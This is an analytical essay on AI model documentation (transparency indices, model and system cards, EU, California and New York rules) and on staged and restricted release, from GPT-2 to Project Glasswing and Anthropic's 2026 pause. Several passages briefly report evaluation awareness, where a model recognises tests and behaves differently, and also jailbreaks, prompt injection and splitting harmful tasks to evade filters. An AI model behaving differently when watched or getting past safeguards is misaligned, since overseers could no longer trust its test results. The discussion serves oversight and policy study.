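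Model cards may need only a few readers if those readers make decisions for many other people. An engineer who sets the threshold for a large platform affects millions of users, even if they have never heard of a model card. ROOST tries to reach such engineers through Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting harmful content. Coop displays a model card by default for every outside detection tool it connects to, and the fields stay empty if the tool's maker has disclosed nothing.

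## How complete and reliable is the documentation that companies publish?

OpenAI chose to publish the racial gap in its child-safety classifier, but another developer could have left it out. When disclosure is voluntary, companies vary widely in how much they publish, and outsiders can rarely check what they disclose.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 concern the resources behind the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release. Two team members independently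 scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time.

Only 7 of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed, so even specialists overlooked facts that some companies had published. Every company could respond to its initial score, and this stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

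The final average was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The next seven companies scored between 26 and 46. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31), but only the higher ones reproduce the stated average.

In 2024 the average was 58. Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presents the fall as a trend across the industry. However, the two averages are hard to compare because the researchers rewrote most of the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the other 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its language model generates text, but now has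 to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. For example, a company can now earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier.

The set of companies also changed, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell by only about six points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60 in 2024.

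Individual cases are better evidence that some companies have become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024, but none of them in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and its transparency score fell from 60 to 31. Writer's score rose by 16 points and IBM's by 31.

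Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret because two things changed between 2024 and 2025. Its flagship model was no longer open-weight, and the company stopped writing its own report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the others. The gap was narrower, at 4.6 against 3.5, on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a change log. A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to fill in the Index's form.

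Wan and colleagues found the most secrecy about training data. Companies satisfied only 15% of the indicators on the size, languages, subjects and accessibility of their data. They were more willing to publish test results, especially flattering ones. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of what their models can do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models. Three reported whether their models' safeguards worked.

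Readers can rarely check the published results. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose, so a company that described poor safety practices in detail could outscore a careful company that said nothing. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, and the results page still showed the 2025 scores.

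### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most models come from smaller developers, many of whom share their work on Hugging Face. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the platform in October 2022. They found model cards for 32,111 (43%) and used a keyword search to see which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
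|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Documentation can include a section that contains little information. Software had written about 85% of the environmental impact sections from a standard template. Only 8.1% of the sections on a model's uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score, which can hide poor results for particular groups.

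Almost all popular models now have model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, 85% had a licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

The last figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. It is still fair to criticise Alibaba's documentation, since someone who downloads a Qwen model and reads the card won't learn that the policy exists. Whether the policy would legally bind that person is a separate question.

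The safety figure probably overstates how well the cards cover safety, because the researchers identified safety content by searching for keywords, which can't distinguish a detailed test result from a stock warning. Chae and colleagues criticize many safety sections for containing only general warnings, without explaining how the developer tested the model or what made its safeguards fail. Developers also rarely disclose in any standard form whether they trained a model on another model's outputs, so users can't tell whether the model's refusal behavior, including any faults, came from another model.

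*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study, found a similar imbalance between technical and safety information in a sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% covered uses outside the model's intended scope, and about 20% covered interpretability (how well people can understand the way a model reaches its outputs). The evaluation figure is far higher than the 15.4% that Liang and colleagues found, probably because the samples and criteria differed.

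These figures cover only the card, so they can miss information that a developer has published elsewhere. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured this effect for 26 models that write code. They looked for evidence on 20 ethical topics, including consent, licensing, working conditions and energy use, and had a language model score the evidence from 0 to 5. The average score was 1.77 for the cards alone and 2.82 when the papers and other documents they referred to were included.

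Reading only the cards can reverse the apparent trend in disclosure. When Xu and colleagues compared newer releases with older ones, they found 14 large declines in disclosure and 7 large improvements using the cards alone, but 7 large declines and 16 large improvements when they included the linked documents. Some links led to documents about a different model or version, so a reader could attribute a result to the wrong one. The linked documents added little information on topics such as wages and working conditions, for which 58% to 85% of the models had no evidence at all.

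### Documentation and popularity

If users preferred well-documented models, developers would have a commercial reason to write better cards. In the 2022 data, more popular models tended to have more documentation. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and the cards of the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. This doesn't show that the cards attracted users, because well-funded teams may produce both good models and good cards.

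Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and was almost 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models with no new card as a control group.

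Downloads of the batch of 16 models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in its control group did not change significantly. Downloads of the batch of 26 models rose by only 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in its control group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but this is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control group as well. The experiment is weak evidence that better cards attract users, and it did not measure whether anyone used the models more safely.

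In 2026, Chae and colleagues found no link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. They measured depth by counting governance-related keywords in each model card, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in that count. The developer mattered more, as cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords and Qwen's contained few.

These findings are compatible, mainly because the studies compared different models. Liang and colleagues compared popular models with tens of thousands of obscure ones, more than half of which had no card, whereas nearly all of the 500 most popular models of 2026 have one. The studies also used different measures, and a long card may consist mostly of installation instructions and contain few governance terms. The difference in measures probably explains some of the disagreement, because card length was linked to popularity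 even among the top models in 2022, when the cards of the top 100 were longer than those of the top 1,000 (521 words against 384).

The experimental result is also consistent with this. If one model in the top 500 has a hundred times as many downloads as another, a 29% increase from a better card would barely show in the comparison. Better cards may therefore help individual models a little without making the best-documented models the most popular. Developers have little to gain commercially from adding safety information, and Chae and colleagues argue for baseline requirements for every model, regardless of popularity.

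### System cards from five large developers

The largest companies publish much longer documents. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review whose author skipped parts of the card. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*.

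Even a card of that length can contain basic errors. Anthropic published the June card on the day it released the models and corrected it two days later. The changelog shows that charts in three sections had been labeled Mythos instead of Fable. The two names refer to one underlying model with different safeguards, so the wrong label could mislead a reader about which safeguards were active in a test. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the corrections, because a silent change would have left early readers with the wrong information.

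Anthropic has kept publishing system cards promptly. Its card for version 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, the week of the release. The company launched version 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and a detailed outside review of that version's card, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), appeared two days later. Extensive documentation is much newer at xAI, where Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model to have any, according to Campsie and colleagues.

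The 2025 Index gives the most systematic comparison of the five companies, though it covers older models: Claude 4, o3, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Grok 3. Each percentage below is the share of indicators that a company satisfied.

| 2025 Index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 |
| How the company acquired training data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
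| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 71% | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| Published risk results at release | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Named outside risk testers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much more about risks and safeguards than the others, but almost nothing about the data and computing power behind their models. Meta did the reverse, so its disclosures are more useful for building on Llama than for judging whether it is safe. Total scores don't show this difference. OpenAI scored only four points higher than Meta overall, although it satisfied three times as many risk indicators.

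The companies' test results are hard to compare directly. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often test different things, and that two results on the same benchmark may come from different versions of it, different software tools or different amounts of reasoning. Some cards report results from dozens of quantitative tests and others from only a few. Scores on several familiar tests have also reached the top of the scale, where small differences mean little.

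Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, can also make published results less reliable. Anthropic reports this behaviour in its own models and warns that it reduces confidence in the results. Such a model could pass every safety test in an accurate card and still behave badly in ordinary use.

Outside testers can correct some of a developer's bias. The evaluator METR contributed a report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities to Anthropic's card, according to the section list in Mowshowitz's review. The card also covers biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or file hijacks an AI agent. But even a detailed card can omit a figure readers need. For example, OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Images omit the false-positive rate.

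### What the law requires companies to document

Companies have made most of these disclosures voluntarily. New laws in Europe and the United States now require some documentation, but they let companies keep much of it private.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model and to give it to regulators on request. Providers must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform those companies, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. For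 models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires safety testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents.

The public therefore sees only a small part of what a company must write down. But the training summary addresses the largest gap in the Index, and Wan and colleagues expect it to raise companies' scores. The Index came too early to measure the effect of these duties, which began in August 2025, with penalties due to start a year later.

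A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. It contains a standard form for describing a model and encourages companies to consider publishing what they enter. For models with systemic risk, signatories also send regulators a safety report and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Of the five companies in the table, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the whole code by the time of the Index, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had signed none of it.

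Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. This gap is weak evidence of the code's effect, because the code appeared midway through the scoring. The gap also shrinks to about four points if IBM is excluded. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's lead researchers, helped to write the code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on public documents. Developers must publish a report on each new "frontier model" no later than its release, covering the model's intended uses, restrictions on use, languages and types of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a general safety framework. For each frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system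 card that contains the required information can serve as the report.

The law also addresses reliability by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. So a developer does not have to report that its filter misses more abuse of Black children, or that its model makes fraud cheaper. It may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, though it must describe and justify what it removes.

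New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training operations that trigger the strictest duties | More than $10^{25}$ | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $10^{26}$ |
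| Main public documents | Summary of training data | Report on each frontier model, and a safety framework from large developers | Safety framework from large developers |
| Incident reports to government | Without undue delay | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

### Which models exceed the thresholds

All three laws use training computation as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but relying on it may exclude some of the models that matter most. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. These included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

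A model can fall below California's threshold and still exceed Europe's. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 4.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

This is nearly five times the European threshold but less than half of California's. European law would therefore presume that the model poses a systemic risk, but California would not require a report on it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

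The result also depends on what each law counts. California's law counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. If the developer in the example spent another $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach $1.08 \times 10^{26}$, and the model would become a frontier model under California law. Kaplan's statement therefore puts most of the year's Claude models outside that definition only if his figures include all this later training.

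The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, also count the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by another model. California's definition does not mention this. A developer could use a lot of computation to generate training data for a small model with a larger one, and the small model might exceed the European threshold partly for that reason while remaining well below California's.

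If Kaplan's figures include everything that California counts, Anthropic could release some of its most advanced models without the report that California requires for a frontier model. The company would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained at least one model above the threshold and its revenue exceeded $500 million. The exemption may make little difference to Anthropic's system cards, because the company already publishes far more than the law requires, but it matters more for a company that discloses only what it must.

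Kaplan also wrote that recent growth in models' capabilities had come more from better algorithms than from additional computation. If that continues, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computation each year, and a fixed threshold will miss more of them. California's law allows for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Only the legislature can change the definition.

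## What does staged or restricted release achieve?

A release decision limits who can use a model, while documentation only informs people about it. The release decision also determines whether the developer can change its mind later.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges generative models on a six-level scale, based on releases between 2018 and 2022.

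| Level | Example | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen | See selected outputs, if the developer announces the model at all | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 in 2019 | Use an early version, or wait | Postpone or cancel later stages |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Send requests through an app or website | Log use, change filters, ban users |
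| Programming interface | GPT-3 | Build products on the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | The same, and limit each customer's requests |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Run, study and modify a copy | Withhold other components, such as training data |
| Fully open | BLOOM | Also study the training data and code | Publish improved versions and hope people switch |

Staged release is hard to place on the scale because it means moving along the scale over time. Solaiman also treats gating, which means admitting only selected users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, a programming interface or a download. Gating is unreliable for downloads because any recipient can share the file.

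By limiting access, a developer may be able to observe how people use the model, repair its safeguards before more users arrive, give others time to prepare, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that keeps a model fully closed has plenty of time but learns nothing about how outsiders would use it. Hosting the model lets the developer observe that use, and a repaired filter then protects every user at once. A programming interface lets outside companies build products on the model, and the developer can still restrict or cut off those products. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer observe, repair or withdraw the copies, so the only benefit left is whatever people did with the time before publication.

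Stages have no standard length. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, which is longer than the 12 days Stability AI allowed for Stable Diffusion.

### GPT-2 in four stages

The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. The company had trained four sizes and expected the larger ones to be more dangerous, so it published the smallest first. The dates and sizes below come from OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

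| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse, bias and detection |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and the code for a detector |

Each stage was a public download, so OpenAI had no usage logs. Instead, it monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It sorted possible abusers into three groups: unskilled people who were curious or ideologically motivated, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies.

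OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 in the forums it monitored, though less often by mid-May. Most of them seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch. It found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code, no large-scale misuse, and only a few explicit plans. In its report, OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

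Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell researchers showed people hand-picked fake news stories. Readers found those from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the score for real New York Times articles. A second study without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This suggested that releasing the largest version would add less risk than the previous release had, which is the kind of evidence a stage should produce.

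Other findings were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent text of the same kind. OpenAI's simplest detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version but only 74% on text from the largest. By November the company had a better detector with an accuracy of about 95%, so the delay produced one useful defence. OpenAI released the full model that month, citing many beneficial uses and minimal evidence of misuse.

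Critics had called the caution excessive from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. An open letter in the magazine The Gradient asked OpenAI to publish the model and compared it to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with because everyone knew what it could do.

Withholding the model also failed to keep others from building similar ones. In August 2019, a group with a member at Brown University published a similar model that cost about $50,000 in computing, partly to show that others could do it. A student at the Technical University of Munich built another but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding the model could no longer stop a motivated person, and expected that the staged release had mainly affected people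 with low or moderate skills.

The feared widespread misuse of GPT-2 never happened. That could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. But the precautions ended in November 2019 and the full model has been freely available since, so the simplest explanation is that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. The staged release was more useful as practice for later releases. It gave OpenAI a template for sharing unreleased models with researchers and a list of practical problems. One was that developers keep unpublished work private, so OpenAI mostly could not find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2.

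### What a quiet stage proves

OpenAI could not quantify its evidence because nobody knew how often people used GPT-2. A provider that hosts a model can count sessions, but even then a stage without incidents proves less than one might expect.

Suppose selected users complete 10,000 sessions and the provider finds no harmful incident. If each session has the same independent probability $p$ of an incident, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

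$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

If the model is then released publicly and people complete 100 million sessions, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 incidents. The true figure may be far lower, or zero, but a stage with no observed incidents doesn't rule out 30,000. To lower the upper limit to 100 incidents, the provider would need 3 million sessions with none observed.

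The calculation assumes that the provider notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only half, the limit doubles to 60,000. A problem that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would almost certainly appear at least once in 10,000, so a short stage works well for finding frequent failures but can't reliably rule out rare disasters.

A more serious difficulty is that early testers are unrepresentative of later users. The developer usually picks people it trusts, and they have given their names, signed an agreement and know that somebody may be watching. If one in 2,000 members of the public would use the model for fraud and vetting turns all of them away, the early stage could run for years without any fraud. Attack methods also take time to develop and spread, since one person may need three months to find a jailbreak that thousands then copy in a day.

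Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. Testers paid to break the safeguards will cause far more incidents than ordinary users, so pooling their sessions with everyone else's gives an incident rate that is accurate for neither group. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, to cover a wider range of uses. Such a board could recruit more varied testers, but any criminals it recruited would be unlikely to behave as they normally do.

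### Structured access

Nobody can predict every misuse during testing, so a developer may want to keep control of a model after its release. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for letting people use a model without possessing it. Anyone who has the weights can both run the model and copy it. If the developer hosts the model instead, people can use it in the ways the developer permits without getting a copy of the weights.

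Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use govern who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as filters, while others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse for medical students. Or it could ask applicants what they intend to do and turn away those who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from removing the controls on use or building a copy without them. For example, a cap on requests makes it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers.

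Developers can instead publish some of the information and hold back the rest. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it fully. Shevlane concludes that practical know-how has no halfway point at which people know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

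By this reasoning, GPT-2's release was not structured access. OpenAI did not control how people used or modified the models, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. The following year, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers, an early example of structured access. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could monitor customers, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules as it learned more.

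The argument is convincing about how much control hosting preserves, but less so about how well providers use it. Users can still split a harmful task into innocent parts or spread it over several accounts. Structured access also fails completely if someone steals the weights. Many academic groups can't afford to host a large model. Shevlane suggests a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which abilities.

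### Verified access and Project Glasswing

With verified access, a provider gives approved users more than it gives the public, as OpenAI does with its child-safety classifier. Access depends on who the user is rather than on what they request. This helps in computer security, where a defender and an attacker may ask the same question about the same flaw.

The most prominent restricted release of 2026 was based on this idea. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page model card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not offering commercially.

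In its launch statement, Anthropic predicted that models with similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It therefore restricted access to gain time, as with GPT-2, but it had a definite plan for using that time. Besides the launch partners, Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, and it set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with CVP, a separate access programme, and created three tiers of access.

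Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software after seven months. It counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the record. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

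These numbers leave out a large part of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the same figures, points out that the public record covers only what Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The total number of fixes may therefore be much higher than 217, but no outsider can say by how much. For open-source software, though, the bottleneck is clearly the time volunteer maintainers have to read reports. Restricting the model slows attackers down but does not give maintainers more time.

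Glasswing also only partly tests the safeguards for a wider release. According to a summary of the system card in hugobowne's *Project Glasswing*, classifiers monitor the partners for misuse but do not block their requests. This gives Anthropic useful data on how often its filters would have interrupted honest security work, but it can't learn from honest partners how well those filters resist a determined attacker.

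### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several decisions that some headlines conflated. One was a pause in the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause had delayed some launches and would last until the classifiers improved.

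Anthropic limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January or later, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. The delay attracted most of the attention, although the model did not exist yet. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale.

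The release pause is the clearest recent case of a developer making release depend on the state of its filters. Stable Diffusion's filter, by contrast, was added at the last minute. The value of Anthropic's condition depends on the standard the classifiers must meet and on whether anyone outside the company can check the result. Some outsiders can now do so, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, Johnson reports.

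A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), one of Amodei's suggestions is to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

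### Government control of releases

The US government had already intervened in releases without such a law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes how the government went on to restrict specific models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

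Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* suggests that the withdrawal followed a jailbreak of the new models' safeguards soon after their release. It quotes Anthropic's account of the order, which barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. To comply, the company had to switch the models off for all customers. They returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

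The episode shows that a company can withdraw models it hosts, whereas no government could have recalled a published file. It also shows that withdrawal can be imprecise, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals but everyone lost access, including people using the models to repair software. Nobody has shown how much harm, if any, the 19 days without access prevented.

The government required Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before Fable 5 could be restored. In *AI #173*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this impossible. He argued that a model that can write secure code must recognise insecure code, so a filter that reliably blocked the dangerous requests would also remove much of the model's ability to program. He is probably right about a filter that uses only the request, but verified access adds information about who is asking.

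Governments could control access in a more orderly way by setting the rules in advance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers. Anyone could use or download deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. More capable models for research and business would require registration and, towards the top of the tier, proof of identity and monitoring. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through hosted systems that record every use and allow the operator to revoke access.

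A model's tier would depend on its capabilities, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The model would be placed in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicated, so a developer could not lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent institutes or a standards body to define the tiers, whereas the developers Shevlane describes set their own terms. Companies would then know the rules before launch, which would have helped Anthropic's customers in June.

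The proposal is untested, and its criteria would need constant revision. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) contrasts the several years that Congress can take to act with how far AI advances in that time. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, but the comparison is fair. An official list of dangerous abilities drawn up in 2022 would hardly have included a model's ability to find thousands of flaws in software.

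### Objections to holding models back

A common objection is that holding models back achieves little because rivals catch up. GPT-2's release history supports this objection, since an outside group published a similar model three months before OpenAI released the largest version. According to Ortutay, Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Open-weight models also follow closed ones within months.

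A delay of a few months can still be useful if somebody uses the time to prepare. A company that repairs a serious flaw in May is safe from that flaw in August, even if another developer releases a capable model in the meantime. The case for delay is much weaker when nobody has a specific task to finish. For example, it is hard to say what the general public should have done in 2019 to prepare for more convincing fake news, beyond trusting what it read a little less.

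Restricted access also tends to favour large companies in rich countries. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Cisco were among Glasswing's partners, while a small firm in Kenya may have the same kinds of flaws in its software but not be invited. Solaiman points out that the largest developers are concentrated in Western countries, although people use their systems everywhere. The June order went further by making nationality the criterion for access.

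Some of the benefit spreads beyond the partners. When a partner fixes an operating system or a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, and Anthropic's credits help organisations that could not otherwise pay. But the Kenyan firm's own program remains unchanged. Once such models become common, the firm will face attackers with comparable tools without having had the same months to prepare.

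Critics also object that structured access gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Wide availability also does not give people equal power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but mostly only the police may lawfully use them on someone, and employees can't simply start using surveillance software on their bosses. This is a good answer to the claim that open release automatically spreads power, but it does not justify letting a company with a commercial interest decide who gets access. Shevlane accepts that governments or independent bodies could set the terms.

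Outside research also suffers, because people who can only send requests to a model cannot study its weights. Shevlane describes one remedy, in which researchers upload a tool for analysing the model and the developer runs it and sends back the results. Money and negotiation are also obstacles. OpenAI's agreements with its four GPT-2 partners took so much work that Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms.

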